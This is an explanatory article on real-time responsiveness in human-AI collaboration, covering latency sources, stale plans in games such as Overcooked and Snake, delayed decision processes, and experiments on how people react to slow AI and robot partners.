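# Real-time responsiveness in human-AI collaboration

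## What does it mean for an AI partner to respond in real time?

In work shared by a person and an AI agent, real-time responsiveness is the agent's ability to act while its action still fits the situation. It matters in simultaneous collaboration, where the person and agent act in parallel without waiting for each other. Latency, the time from an event or request to the agent's response, causes a problem there that it doesn't cause in a chat window, because the task moves on in the meantime. Most of the agents discussed here are large language models connected to some means of acting, such as a game character or a web browser.

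The cooperative cooking game Overcooked shows the problem on a small scale. Two cooks share a kitchen and fill orders against the clock. In *LLM-Powered Hierarchical Language Agent for Real-time Human-AI Coordination*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2023) built a version in which one cook is a person and the other is an AI agent. The person might put chopped tomato and lettuce on to cook, then leave the soup to the agent and go to chop an onion for the next order. The soup takes 15 seconds to cook. If it then sits in the pot for 25 seconds, it burns and the pot catches fire. Putting the fire out takes 5 seconds, and someone still has to scrape the charred soup into the bin. The order lapses after 60 seconds. A soup served in time earns 15 points, a missed order loses 5, and the game lasts 100 seconds.

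In that kitchen, an agent can correctly decide to plate the soup but get there after it has burned. Liu and colleagues saw this happen when GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI language model, chose every high-level move without help from a faster component. The agent took 4.16 seconds on average to turn a command into a move, and it often overcooked its dishes. The human player in that test only chopped ingredients and said little or nothing.

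### Two loops

Programmers usually connect an agent to its environment with a turn-based loop, in which the world waits until the agent has answered. Wen, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments*, set this loop beside a real-time one. In simplified form:

```
# Turn-based
repeat:
    state  = observe()
    action = think(state)              # no limit; nothing else moves
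    world.step(action)

# Real-time
repeat every T seconds:                # T = update interval
    state  = observe()
    action = think(state, limit = T)
    world.step(action or DEFAULT)      # e.g. stand still
```

In the first loop, the kitchen doesn't change while the agent thinks, however long that takes. In the second, the environment updates at a fixed interval, whether or not the agent has an action ready. If it doesn't, the program applies a default action. Some agents keep reasoning past the time limit for many passes of the loop, and the program applies the default action on each pass.

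The designer has to pick that default, and no choice suits every task. In the Overcooked game that Wen and colleagues use, the agent stands idle. In their Snake game, it keeps moving in the same direction, which may be towards a wall. Standing idle can also cause problems, even though it looks safer, because a cook who stops in a narrow passage gets in the other cook's way.

In *Learning to Reason in Real-Time*, a paper on training agents against a running clock, Schneider, Schneider and colleagues (2026) observe that the real-time loop behaves exactly like the turn-based one once the update interval is long enough. "Real time" therefore describes the agent's speed relative to the task's, not a fixed number of milliseconds. An agent that needs two seconds per move may be a good partner for filling in a form. It would be a poor one in the kitchen that Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) use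 in *Leveraging Dual Process Theory in Language Agent Framework*, where the environment updates every 0.25 seconds and each cook can make one move per update.

### Overcooked as a test environment

Much of the evidence on this subject comes from versions of the video game Overcooked. In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) adapted the commercial game to test whether agents that had practised only with other agents could coordinate with people, not to study latency. In their version, players put three onions in a pot, wait 20 timesteps, put the soup in a dish and serve it for 20 points. The soup never burns, however long it stays in the pot. Each player has six possible actions, including doing nothing.

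Later groups added time pressure. Liu and colleagues introduced chopping, expiring orders and fire. In Zhang and colleagues' version, the cooks make burgers, and overcooked beef starts the fire. The agent's partner also differs between studies. Liu and colleagues recruited 60 volunteers to play with their agents, whereas Wen and colleagues paired their agent with a script that carries onions to a pot or a counter at random. The script does not get impatient or change its plan when the agent is slow, so the agent's score is evidence about timing but provides little evidence about people.

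Two further features make the game easier than most shared work. In Zhang and colleagues' version, both players can see the whole kitchen and everything the other does. Liu and colleagues let the human player pause the game to type a message to the agent, so some of the conversation doesn't have to happen in real time.

### Where the time goes

Latency has several parts, and they do not all shrink together when a model gets faster.

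The agent first has to observe that something has changed. *Realtime-Bench* (Tang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests models working alone on 50 games and web tasks. It sends the model one screenshot per second, so a change can be nearly a second old before the model receives it, however fast the model thinks.

Next the request travels over the network, may wait in a queue at the provider, and reaches the model, which has to read the input in a stage called prefill. The model processes the input in parallel, so prefill is quick for short inputs, but it takes longer as the input grows. Epoch AI, a research group, measured the time from sending a request to receiving the first piece of text, with reasoning switched off and a one-word answer. For OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol, this took about 1.3 seconds with 50,000 tokens of input (a token is a unit of text, often a short word or part of a longer one) and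 about 17.4 seconds with 850,000. An agent that carries the full history of a long job in its input can therefore be slow to start answering, although providers can shorten the wait by storing the results of earlier reading.

Then the model generates its output, one token at a time. This stage usually dominates when the model reasons at length.

Finally, the agent has to carry out its decision. In Liu and colleagues' kitchen, chopping one ingredient takes eight interactions with the chopping board. At the agent's normal pace of 2.5 actions per second, that takes at least 3.2 seconds, not counting the walk to fetch the ingredient. Some tests leave out execution time. Realtime-Bench, for example, does not advance its clock while the computer executes a click.

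### Tokens into seconds

For the generating stage there is a handy approximation:

T = N × t

The delay T is the number of tokens the model generates, N, multiplied by the time per token, t. If a model writes 500 tokens at 20 milliseconds each, T is 10 seconds. In that time, a kitchen that updates every 0.25 seconds updates 40 times, and a person playing at 2.5 moves per second makes 25 moves.

The formula holds up well in practice. Wen and colleagues compared token counts with running times on the official service for DeepSeek models and found an almost perfectly linear relationship, at about 47 milliseconds per token. Their fitted line also includes a constant of about 335 seconds, which the short formula leaves out. They argue that reading time becomes negligible when the output is long. But Epoch AI's figures show that when the input is very long and the answer is short, nearly all the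 delay comes from reading time, which the formula leaves out.

A speed of 20 milliseconds per token is within the range of the following figures. MLCommons (2026), the industry consortium behind the MLPerf speed tests, allows companies that submit results with the model DeepSeek-R1 up to 15 milliseconds per token in its "interactive" category and up to 80 in its ordinary server category. Tang and colleagues assume 64 tokens per second, or about 16 milliseconds per token, for a simulated clock that advances with each token a model generates. Across these rates, generating 500 tokens would take between 7.5 and 40 seconds.

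| Rate | Time per token | Delay for 500 tokens | Updates of 0.25 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLCommons, interactive limit | 15 ms | 7.5 s | 30 |
| Tang and colleagues, simulated clock | about 16 ms | 7.8 s | 31 |
| Worked example above | 20 ms | 10 s | 40 |
| Wen and colleagues, measured | 47 ms | 23.5 s | 94 |
| MLCommons, server limit | 80 ms | 40 s | 160 |

Five hundred tokens is not much for a reasoning model, a language model trained to write out intermediate steps before it answers. Even if the person never sees those steps, each token adds to T. More reasoning therefore means more delay unless faster hardware or a smaller model cuts the time per token enough to compensate. Tang and colleagues give an example from Gomoku, a board game, with a ten-second limit per move. The limit appeared in the reasoning of Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, but the model kept re-checking coordinates. Its first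 decision took 1,501 tokens and 12.52 seconds, so it missed the limit even at roughly 8 milliseconds per token, more than twice as fast as the worked example.

The formula can also be used to check whether the label "real-time" fits. In one setting of their Real-Time Reasoning Gym, a collection of three games, Wen and colleagues allow 8,000 tokens per game step, which takes about six minutes at the rate they measured. The setting is useful for comparing agent designs, but it is much slower than a person would cook.

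### Averages, tails and deadlines

An average response time can hide the slow responses that cause problems. If an agent answers in 1 second 99 times out of 100 and in 30 seconds once, its average is only 1.29 seconds, but the one slow answer takes long enough for a soup to burn. If the agent makes 100 decisions during a job, each with an independent 1-in-100 chance of being slow, the chance of at least one slow answer is about 63%. Engineers call the response time of these slowest cases the tail latency and usually state it as a percentile. For instance, MLCommons sets its interactive limit for the first token at 1.5 seconds at the 99th percentile, meaning that 99 requests in 100 must meet it.

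Liu and colleagues' measurements show that a model with a faster average response can be less consistent. GPT-3.5 alone took an average of 4.16 seconds to choose a high-level move, with a standard deviation of 1.01. A smaller model working alone averaged 2.30 seconds, but with a standard deviation of 1.81. At two standard deviations above the mean, the times are 6.2 and 5.9 seconds, so the smaller model is only slightly faster, though this comparison is rough because response times rarely follow a bell curve. Some of the variation comes from outside the model. Epoch AI suspects that queueing and routing at the provider account for much of the variation it saw between requests.

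Whether the average delay or the tail of the distribution matters more depends on the deadline. A response loses value after a soft deadline and counts as a failure after a hard one. A single soup can have both. Once it is ready, every second it stays in the pot holds up the next order, and after 25 seconds a fire starts. The average delay is most of what a designer needs to know to estimate the hold-up, but to estimate the risk of fire they need to know how often the agent takes longer than the time that remains.

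### Why the problem is easy to miss

Language-model agents have had their greatest success in tasks where nothing changes while they think. Most web pages stay the same during that time, and so does a code file unless someone else is editing it. Schneider and colleagues point out that developers also train agents on such tasks, so time is in effect frozen for the agent. Liu and colleagues similarly noted in 2023 that delay hardly matters in code generation but matters a great deal in a fast game. A developer who tests an agent only on unchanging tasks will see slow answers as a matter of cost or convenience.

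Tang and colleagues measured what such tests leave out by running the same tasks with the clock stopped and with the clock running. Claude Opus 5, at high reasoning effort, completed 70% of the tasks with the clock stopped and 14% with it running. The best of the twelve models they tested in October 2026 completed 44% with the clock running.

Speed alone does not close the gap. The fastest model in the comparison, Jev 1.13, responded in under a second but succeeded in all three attempts on only 8% of the tasks. Tang and colleagues also had 27 people try the same tasks, each working alone. In the games, the people succeeded 72% of the time, compared with 31.7% for the best agent. But on the web tasks, which came with detailed and unfamiliar instructions, the people succeeded only 7.3% of the time, compared with 52.2% for GPT-6 Astra. An agent that responds slowly can still finish before a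 person when most of the work is reading.

### Three claims to test

None of this shows how delay affects a person working alongside the agent. People who build and study such agents make three claims about this effect, and each needs a different kind of evidence.

One concern is that slow agents frustrate their partners. *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) tested waits of 2, 9 and 20 seconds before a model began to answer. It suggests that even small delays may disrupt synchronous work, though its participants faced no real consequences for waiting.

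Delay also breaks the shared world model, which is what both partners believe about the task, each other's current action and what comes next. Carroll and colleagues describe how this can happen even without delay. A person is about to fetch a plate for a finished soup, but the agent expects the person to go for an onion and heads for a plate too. A slow agent could make the same mistake by acting on what the person was doing ten seconds ago.

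The most serious claim is that delay can make joint work unsafe. In Overcooked, players lose points and perhaps a pot when a response is late. A late response from a robot or vehicle could injure someone, and a person who has grown used to the delay would be no safer.

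## How does a plan go out of date while the agent is thinking?

An agent that responds late has chosen its action for a situation that may no longer exist. Schneider and colleagues use the term "stale state problem" for reasoning from a description of the world that was true when the agent observed it but is false by the time the agent acts. They found that a small language model trained on the games Frogger and Snake with the clock stopped lost at least 97% of its reward when the clock ran fast.

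### One decision from observation to action

In Snake, the player steers a snake around a grid and must avoid running into anything fatal. *The World Won't Wait* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a game in which the snake moved once every 667 milliseconds. At update 201, the agent observed the board and chose to turn left, which was safe from that position. The answer took 824 milliseconds, and in that time the snake moved down because the agent's previous instruction was still in force. The left turn then took effect from the wrong cell, and at update 203 the snake hit a decoy that ended the game.

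Pan and colleagues distinguish response latency, the time from the observation to the agent's answer, from action age, the time from the observation to the moment the action takes effect. Action age therefore includes any wait for the next update. If the agent observed the board right at update 201 and its turn took effect at update 203, the action was 1,334 milliseconds old, although the answer took only 824 milliseconds.

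Kang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Win Fast or Lose Slow*, put the general point into a formula. When nothing changes during the agent's thinking, the reward depends on the action and on what the agent observed. When the world moves, the reward for one decision is

r = R(a, E at time t + Δ)

Here a is the action, t is the time of the observation, Δ is the delay, and E is the environment. The agent picks a using information from time t, but the action's value depends on the environment at t + Δ. Extra thinking may therefore produce a better answer to the situation at t while making that situation a poorer guide to the one at t + Δ.

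### Counting the delay in steps

Seconds are a poor unit for comparing a robot with a cooking game, because the two act at different rates. Robotics researchers count the control steps that pass during the agent's thinking. Agouzoul (2026), in *Understanding Asynchronous Inference Methods for Vision-Language-Action Models*, uses the definition

d = floor(inference time / control period)

The control period is the time between one action and the next, and "floor" means rounding down to a whole number. The robot rows below use Agouzoul's figures for a robot that acts 50 times a second.

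| Case | Inference time | Control period | d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot model on a consumer graphics card | 31.1 ms | 20 ms | 1 |
| Robot model on the robot's own computer | 52.6 ms | 20 ms | 2 |
| Robot model on a slow cloud server over 4G | 273.4 ms | 20 ms | 13 |
| The Snake game above | 824 ms | 667 ms | 1 |
| A 4.16-second answer in a kitchen that updates every 0.25 s | 4,160 ms | 250 ms | 16 |

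A delay of one step was enough to kill the snake. Agouzoul tested longer delays on a simulated robot arm that handles objects without a human partner. The arm carries out short batches of precomputed actions, and Agouzoul delayed the observations it received. With no delay and no correction method, the arm succeeded in about 61% of attempts. When the observations were 20 steps (0.4 seconds) old, it succeeded in only 10–12%.

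### Putting the pending actions into the state

The standard mathematical model of such problems is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state, and a reward. It is based on the Markov property, which means that what happens next depends only on the current state and action.

With delay, an agent's current observation is not always enough to determine the right action. Suppose the agent sees its cook one step away from the counter. Whether the cook should now reach for a plate depends on whether the agent has already sent a command to step forward that has not yet taken effect.

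If the delay is constant and known, there is an exact remedy. Derman, Dalal and Mannor (2021), in *Acting in Delayed Environments with Non-Stationary Markov Policies*, describe a process in which every action takes effect m steps after the agent chooses it. They add the queue of pending actions to the state:

x = (s, a₁, a₂, …, aₘ)

With the queue included, the agent again has all the information that the model requires. *Markov decision processes with delays and asynchronous cost collection* (Katsikopoulos and Engelbrecht, 2003) had already shown that a process with constant or random delays can be reduced to one without delays that differs only in the size of its state space. A constant delay has the same mathematical effect whether it applies to the agent's observations or its actions.

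The size of that state space is a serious drawback. With |S| states, |A| actions and a delay of m steps, the enlarged process has |S| × |A|^m states. In a kitchen with six possible actions and four updates a second, a one-second delay allows 6⁴ = 1,296 different queues, while a four-second delay allows about 2.8 trillion. Derman and colleagues proved that the number of rounds needed by policy iteration, a classic method for solving these processes, can grow at the same exponential rate.

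A language model that stops to think usually has a much simpler queue. It issues no new actions in the meantime, so the queue holds only default actions, such as "keep going straight". If the response time were known to be two steps, the agent could work out where its snake would be by then. But response time varies from one decision to the next, so it is rarely known in advance. *Reinforcement Learning with Random Delays* (2020) shows that when delays vary, the state has to include at least as many past actions as there are steps in the longest possible delay. The slowest responses therefore determine the size of the problem, even if most responses are quick.

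### Why a partner's moves limit the remedy

The queue contains the agent's own actions and nobody else's. A small example from Derman and colleagues shows what that leaves out. A world has two states, and at every step it switches to the other one with probability p, whatever the agent does. One action earns a point in the first state and the other action earns a point in the second. The agent's choice takes effect m steps later. If the agent follows a fixed rule based on the state it sees, the best total it can expect is

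(1 + (2p − 1)^m) / (2(1 − γ))

where γ, a number below 1, makes later rewards count for less. The part that depends on delay is the chance of earning the point at any one step, (1 + (2p − 1)^m) / 2. If p is 1, the world alternates perfectly and delay costs nothing. If p is 0.9, the chance is 90% after one step, 70% after four and 51% after sixteen, which is barely better than tossing a coin. Adding the pending actions to the state doesn't help at all here, because they have no influence on the switching.

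A person's next move is much like that switching state. The agent can predict some moves with high probability, such as that someone carrying a chopped onion is on the way to a pot. But each further step adds choices that the agent hasn't seen, so its forecast gets weaker the longer it thinks.

People also react to the delay. A human cook who sees the agent standing still may plate the soup, which makes the agent's plan to plate it useless. The mathematical remedy assumes that the probabilities of the next state follow a fixed rule, but a person learns during the game and may start to work around a slow partner. *Delay-Aware Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative and Competitive Environments* (2020) warns of a related problem among software agents trained together, where one agent's delay can spread to the others.

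### An illustration: how long does a plan stay valid?

The numbers in this illustration are invented. Suppose that something relevant to the agent's plan changes every five seconds on average, at random, and that any such change makes the plan wrong. The probability that the plan is still valid after t seconds is then

P(valid) = e^(−t/5)

| Time since the observation | Probability that the plan is still valid |
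|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 0.90 |
| 1 s | 0.82 |
| 4 s | 0.45 |
| 10 s | 0.14 |

An agent that answers in one second will usually act on a valid plan, but if it takes four seconds, the plan will be out of date more often than not. The plan also keeps aging while the agent carries it out. If the agent thinks for four seconds and then acts for six, its last move depends on an observation that is ten seconds old.

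Real tasks are less regular than this. A pot that burns after 25 seconds is predictable, so an agent can plan for it. A partner's choices also tend to come in clusters. Someone who has just started chopping will probably be busy for a few seconds, so a delay then may do little harm. The same delay as they put down the knife could make the plan wrong, because that is when they decide what to do next.

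### How often to reconsider

Researchers in AI planning worked on this problem long before language models existed. *Introducing the Tileworld* (Pollack and Ringuette, 1990) presents a simulated grid where a robot pushes tiles into holes that appear and disappear while it works. Experimenters can adjust both the robot and the world, including how fast the world changes. Pollack and Ringuette argued that an agent is unlikely to decide rationally if it ignores how long its reasoning takes and what changes in the meantime. They hypothesized that no single policy for managing this reasoning would suit every environment.

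Kinny and Georgeff (1991) varied how often an agent in a simplified Tileworld stopped to reconsider its plan. A "bold" agent carried out its whole plan before reconsidering, while a "cautious" agent reconsidered at every opportunity. The bold agent did better when the world changed slowly, because the cautious one spent time re-examining plans that were still good. The cautious agent did better when the world changed quickly. The results also depended on how much information the agent had and how reliably its actions worked.

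The advice to reconsider more often in a fast world is of limited use to an agent that reconsiders slowly. In the five-second illustration, if an agent takes four seconds to revise its plan, the new plan has only a 45% chance of being valid when it is ready. Checking more often won't raise that chance unless each check is also faster. Tileworld also has no human partner, and the experimenter sets the rates at which holes open and close.

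### Real-Time Reasoning Gym: planning against reacting

Wen and colleagues compared the two extremes using language models. Their reactive agent, built on DeepSeek-V3, chose one move per update without extended reasoning. Their planning agent, built on the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, reasoned for as long as it needed, then listed moves for the program to carry out.

Each of the three games in Wen and colleagues' gym has a different source of change. In Freeway, the player crosses lanes of traffic and goes back to the start if hit by a car. In Snake, food appears and then vanishes after a fixed number of steps. In Overcooked, the change comes from the other cook, a script that carries onions. The researchers raised the difficulty by lengthening the road crossing, adding obstacles for the snake, or extending the kitchen counter.

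The gym's clock counts tokens instead of seconds, so the speed of the hardware doesn't affect the scores. The game updates each time the agent has had time to generate a set number of tokens, which is 32,000, 16,000, 8,000 or 4,000 depending on the setting. At the rate that Wen and colleagues measured, the game updates about every 25 minutes at the slowest setting and every three minutes at the fastest. They ran each setting 32 times, with four samples of the model's output for each of eight versions of the game, and scaled the scores from 0 to 1.

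At medium difficulty, the planning agent's average fell from 0.92 to 0.05 as the clock sped up:

| Tokens per update | Freeway | Snake | Overcooked | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.84 | 0.92 |
| 16,000 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| 8,000 | 0.23 | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| 4,000 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.05 |

The reactive agent averaged about 0.39 at all these speeds because it always answered in time, so it did worse than the other agent at 16,000 tokens per update but better at 8,000. It did poorly on harder games, however. At 8,000 tokens per update, its average fell from 0.89 on easy games to 0.15 on hard ones.

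The planning agent's scores fell earliest in Snake, probably because a stale move can run the snake into a wall and kill it. In Freeway, a player hit by a car can start again, and in Overcooked, an idle cook only loses time. The Overcooked score rose from 0.84 to 1.00 under a faster clock, which is a reason not to read much into small differences between settings.

The main pattern also held outside this setup. When Wen and colleagues ran the games in real time at six minutes per update, the planning agent scored 0.12 in Freeway, 0.04 in Snake and zero in Overcooked. With the newer DeepSeek-V3.2 on hard games, the planning agent's average score dropped from 0.81 at the slowest clock to below 0.01 at the fastest.

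### How the snake died

Wen and colleagues traced one Snake game in which both agents failed, for different reasons. The planning agent's failure went as follows:

1. At step 1, the agent read the board and began to reason.
2. The game moved on before the agent had an answer. The program applied the default action, so the snake kept moving left.
3. At step 3, the agent was still reasoning about the board from step 1. It correctly worked out that going straight for the nearest food would lead to a collision, and that there was enough time to eat it later.
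4. When the agent finished, the program carried out its moves from the snake's new position. The agent had not allowed for the distance the snake had travelled, and the snake crashed into a wall.

Suppose, for example, that the agent sees four free cells between the snake's head and the left wall, and plans to go left three times and then up. If the snake moves left twice by default while the agent is thinking, only two free cells remain, and the third move of the plan hits the wall.

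The reactive agent had the snake's exact position, but at step 3 it moved toward the nearest food, which made a collision three steps later unavoidable. AgileThinker, which Wen and colleagues built by running a planner and a reactive model side by side, avoided the collision.

Writing the plan as a short program can also make it less likely to go out of date. In another version of the test, DeepSeek-R1 wrote a program that chose each move from the current state of the game. At 8,000 tokens per update, these programs beat the fixed lists of moves in all three games, for example by 0.70 to 0.23 in Freeway. But with plenty of time, the programs did much worse than the lists in Snake, scoring 0.21 against 0.96, because a short program could not capture all the reasoning the game needs. In Overcooked, one program left the cook idle with an onion in hand when every pot was full, although the cook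 could have put the onion down and served a finished soup.

### Separating staleness from difficulty

*Gym-Anything-RT* (Aggarwal and Welleck, 2026) separated the effect of timing from the difficulty of the task by running the same 100 small visual games at normal speed, slowed down, and paused while the model thought. In one game, the player has to type a code on a keyboard whose keys keep moving, so a click can land where a key used to be. GPT-6 Astra at very high reasoning effort passed 9% of the games at normal speed, 48% when they ran 16 times slower, 57% at 64 times slower, and 75% when they paused. Most of its failures at normal speed were therefore due to timing. Extra reasoning effort raised its pass rate by 17 percentage points with the games paused, but by only one point at normal speed.

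Pan and colleagues found that the ranking of two models can reverse when a game keeps running while they think. GPT-6.1-sol took about 19 seconds per response, and Jev, a model that picks from a list of options, took about half a second. GPT-6.1-sol did better in five of six games when the games paused for each answer. When the games kept running, it averaged 1.51 points out of 100 and Jev averaged 13.51. Jev's score in a game about timing a bird's flaps did not fall without the pauses. Pan and colleagues suggest that this game may be more forgiving because the agent can schedule several flaps ahead.

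Faster servers would recover only part of the loss. On Tang and colleagues' simulated clock, which ignores the provider's speed, Claude Opus 5 completed 30% of the tasks, about twice its rate in real time but less than half its rate with the clock stopped. Gemini 3.8 Flash completed 34%, compared with 24% in real time and 70% with the clock stopped.

None of these 2026 tests had a person and an agent share a task, but Aggarwal and Welleck had one of the human authors play 20 of their games at normal speed without having seen them before. That person passed nine and averaged 2.2 minutes per game, while GPT-6 Astra took 7.2 minutes per attempt across the full set. This is only one player and a small sample, but it suggests that in joint work the person may often notice a change well before the agent responds to it.

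## How do people react to a slow AI partner?

People who have worked with both slow and fast AI agents tend to prefer the fast ones and get more done with them. The agents usually differ in other ways too, so it is harder to tell how much of this comes from speed. Experiments that vary only the delay are mostly small, and in many of them the person and the machine take turns.

### Sixty volunteers and three agents

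In 2023, Liu and colleagues had people play the cooking game where soup can burn alongside three language-model agents. Their own design, the Hierarchical Language Agent (HLA), uses a slow language model to interpret requests, a smaller and faster one to choose high-level moves, and a script to carry them out. The other two agents were cut-down versions of HLA. One used the slow model (GPT-3.5) to choose every high-level move. The other used the small model (a compressed version of Meta's Llama 2) without the slow one. Developers have since replaced both models, so the response times from 2023 don't show how long an agent would need today.

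Each of the 60 volunteers played with all three agents in one of four kitchens, 15 to a kitchen. The Ring and Bottleneck kitchens tested ordinary cooperation. Partition kept the two cooks completely apart, so neither could finish an order alone. Quick had more orders open at once and a faster pace. The volunteers played at least one practice round with each agent, then one round with each in which they tried to score as high as possible.

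The scores, useful moves and fires below come from the competitive rounds. The response times come from a separate test in which the researchers gave each agent a fixed set of commands.

| | Slow model only | Small model only | HLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time to a high-level move | 4.16 s | 2.30 s | 1.07 s |
| Average score in Ring | 80.9 | 92.5 | 114.4 |
| Average score in Partition | 33.0 | 57.7 | 100.3 |
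| Average score in Bottleneck | 102.4 | 103.8 | 130.3 |
| Average score in Quick | 60.8 | 71.2 | 117.2 |
| Useful share of chopping moves | 56.9% | 76.6% | 82.8% |
| Useful share of cooking moves | 75.5% | 83.3% | 95.0% |
| Useful share of serving moves | 27.3% | 85.0% | 100% |
| Frequency of fires | 0.118 | 0.059 | 0.029 |

Across the four kitchens, the volunteers averaged about 69 points with the slow-model agent, 81 with the small-model agent and 116 with HLA. Individual scores varied widely, partly because each finished order adds 15 to 20 points at once. In the Quick kitchen, the standard deviation was between 45 and 50 points for every agent.

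A move counted as useful if it helped with the task when the agent carried it out, so moves that were wrong from the start or became impossible while the agent was thinking did not count. The slow-model agent did worst at serving, where a late decision is often worthless.

HLA's lead over the slow-model agent was largest in Partition (67 points) and Quick (56 points), compared with 34 in Ring and 28 in Bottleneck. The gap in Partition was probably large because the volunteers could not do a slow partner's share of the work. Different people played in each kitchen, though, so this comparison is rough. Responding faster also didn't always raise the score much. In Bottleneck, the small-model agent chose moves in little more than half the time the slow-model agent took, but its average score was only 1.4 points higher.

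When volunteers ranked the agents after the competitive round, the share who preferred HLA to the slow-model agent exceeded the share with the opposite preference by as much as 50 percentage points. The small-model agent also beat the slow-model agent, by about 30 points overall and about 20 points on the quality of its communication. In their feedback, volunteers attributed the difference in communication mainly to the slow-model agent's latency. This is the study's most direct evidence that people disliked the delay itself, because they preferred the small-model agent even though it was much worse at working out ambiguous requests in a separate test.

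### Other differences between the agents

That separate test shows why the scores don't measure the effect of delay alone. Liu and colleagues gave each agent ten commands of each of three kinds and counted a command as failed if the agent usually didn't complete it within 60 seconds. HLA passed all the commands that gave a quantity, such as "Chop 3 Lettuce", while the slow-model agent passed 40% and the small-model agent 60%. HLA passed 90% of the hints, such as a remark that an order was about to lapse, and the other two each passed 60%. HLA therefore understood people better as well as answering sooner, although the time limit may have caused some of the slow-model agent's failures.

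When a player asked for a particular soup at the start of a game, the small-model agent also kept making that soup after the order was gone, because it couldn't detect that it had already fulfilled the request. Volunteers who ranked the agent below HLA may have been reacting to this flaw rather than to the extra second it took per move.

Ambiguous requests, such as "Chop 1 more", offer a fairer comparison because HLA and the slow-model agent both passed 70% of them. The average completion time was 27.8 seconds for HLA and 39.6 seconds for the slow-model agent, with each failure counted as 60 seconds. Without the failures, the averages are about 14 and 31 seconds, so a person would have waited about twice as long for the slow-model agent to finish.

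A cleaner experiment would give everyone the same agent but delay its responses for some participants. The game would also have to keep running during the delay, and not every study that uses Overcooked works this way. In *Beyond Partner Diversity* (Sheng and Paleja, 2026), 30 people cooked with trained agents, but the game advanced only when every player, human or machine, had chosen an action. The results are about coordination, and a slow agent could not have lowered the team's score.

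### Adding delay to a robot

Robotics researchers have run experiments closer to this design. In Stedtler, Fantasia and colleagues (2024), *Is there Really an Effect of Time Delays on Perceived Fluency*, 17 people played tic-tac-toe with a humanoid robot called Epi. The researchers used the Wizard of Oz method, in which a person secretly controls some or all of a robot's behavior. Epi played without a delay for one group, with a 4-second delay for another and with a 10-second delay for the third. People tended to find the interaction less fluent after delays, but the groups did not differ significantly in their ratings of fluency, trust, likability or how human and alive the robot seemed. With only five or six people per group on average, the experiment could have missed anything but a large effect, so it doesn't show that a 10-second delay is harmless.

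In *Fast Handovers with a Robot Character*, Pan, Knoop and colleagues at Disney tested much shorter delays in a task where both partners move at once. They asked 18 employees of Walt Disney Imagineering to hand a large ring to a robot with a bear's head and then take it back. The robot started reaching before the ring arrived and adjusted its path as the person's hand moved. Its reaction time was 0.03 seconds (faster than a person's), 0.25 seconds (about the same as a person's) or 0.75 seconds. The researchers also used three arm speeds. Every participant tried all nine combinations, with four exchanges in each, and rated the robot's warmth and competence, and the discomfort it caused, on seven-point scales.

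The human-like delay of 0.25 seconds came out best. Pan, Knoop and colleagues report that, compared with this delay, people found the robot less warm with the long delay, by 0.33 points, and more discomforting with no added delay, by 0.25 points. Their table of average scores instead links the lower warmth to no added delay and the greater discomfort to the long delay, apparently because of swapped labels. Either way, the 0.25-second delay beat each extreme on one measure. The effects were small, and the delay made no clear difference to how competent the robot seemed. Still, half a second was enough to change people's ratings in a handover, whereas the delays in tic-tac-toe were 4 and 10 seconds.

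### Measuring fluency

Ratings depend on what people notice and remember, so researchers also measure the timing of the work itself. Guy Hoffman (2019) proposed four such measures of fluency, or how smoothly a person and a robot work together:

- **Human idle time** is the share of the task during which the person is doing nothing.
- **Robot idle time** is the same for the robot.
- **Concurrent activity** is the share during which both are active.
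- **Functional delay** is the total time between the end of one partner's action and the start of the other's, as a share of the task. It can be negative if one starts before the other has finished.

Suppose a cooking job takes 60 seconds. The person finishes chopping, and the agent starts cooking 4 seconds later. When the soup is ready, the person starts plating it after 1 second, and the agent then takes 4 seconds to start serving. These gaps add up to a functional delay of 9 seconds, or 15% of the job. If the agent had set off for the pot 2 seconds before the person finished chopping, the first gap would have been −2 seconds and the functional delay 3 seconds, or 5% of the job.

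An agent that responds slowly when its turn comes adds to functional delay, but it adds to human idle time only if the person has nothing else to do. In the example, someone who used the 4-second gaps to chop for the next order would lose little time, but someone who had to wait for the agent would be idle for 8 seconds.

It is less certain how well these measures match what people feel. Weiss, Jacotin and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing the Fluency of Human-Robot Interactions*, showed online participants videos of a person and a robot arm working at a table, with about 50 viewers for each measure. When functional delay fell from 7.7% of the task to −5.0%, most ratings did not change, though there was weak evidence that viewers thought the robot contributed more to the team's fluency. The clearest result was that viewers found the team more fluent when both partners were active for 49% of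 the task than when both were active for 28%. However, the viewers were watching someone else wait, which may be much less annoying than having to wait.

In another experiment, 24 people did a sorting task in a space they shared with a robot. They rated the work as more fluent and engaging when they and the robot worked simultaneously than when they took turns, mainly because they spent less time idle, though preferences differed from person to person. Someone who has to wait for each of a slow agent's moves is effectively taking turns, even if the designer meant them to work in parallel.

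### Gaps in conversation

People bring expectations about timing from talking with other people. *Mitigating Response Delays in Free-Form Conversations with LLM-powered Intelligent Virtual Agents* (Maslych, Hmaiti et al., 2025) summarizes studies that put the average gap between speakers at under a second. Some replies begin before the other person has finished. The studies also suggest that a response starts to feel unnatural after about two seconds and that a silence longer than four seconds can disrupt the conversation. A pause of 4.5 to 5 seconds can come across as a "no".

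In one experiment, 54 people in virtual reality talked to nine characters, such as a shop clerk and a hotel receptionist, whose replies were generated by a language model. The delay before a character answered was 1.5, 4.0 or 6.5 seconds. The system could not respond faster than 1.5 seconds, so even the shortest delay was long by the standards of human conversation.

People rated the characters as slower with each increase in delay. Compared with a 1.5-second delay, a 6.5-second delay also made the characters seem less engaging and less competent, and made people less willing to talk to them again. Of the 54 participants, 31 chose a character with a 1.5-second delay as their favorite, and 33 chose one with a 6.5-second delay as their least favorite. If delay had made no difference, each number would have been about 18. This is stronger evidence than the tic-tac-toe experiment, because more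 people took part and each experienced every delay.

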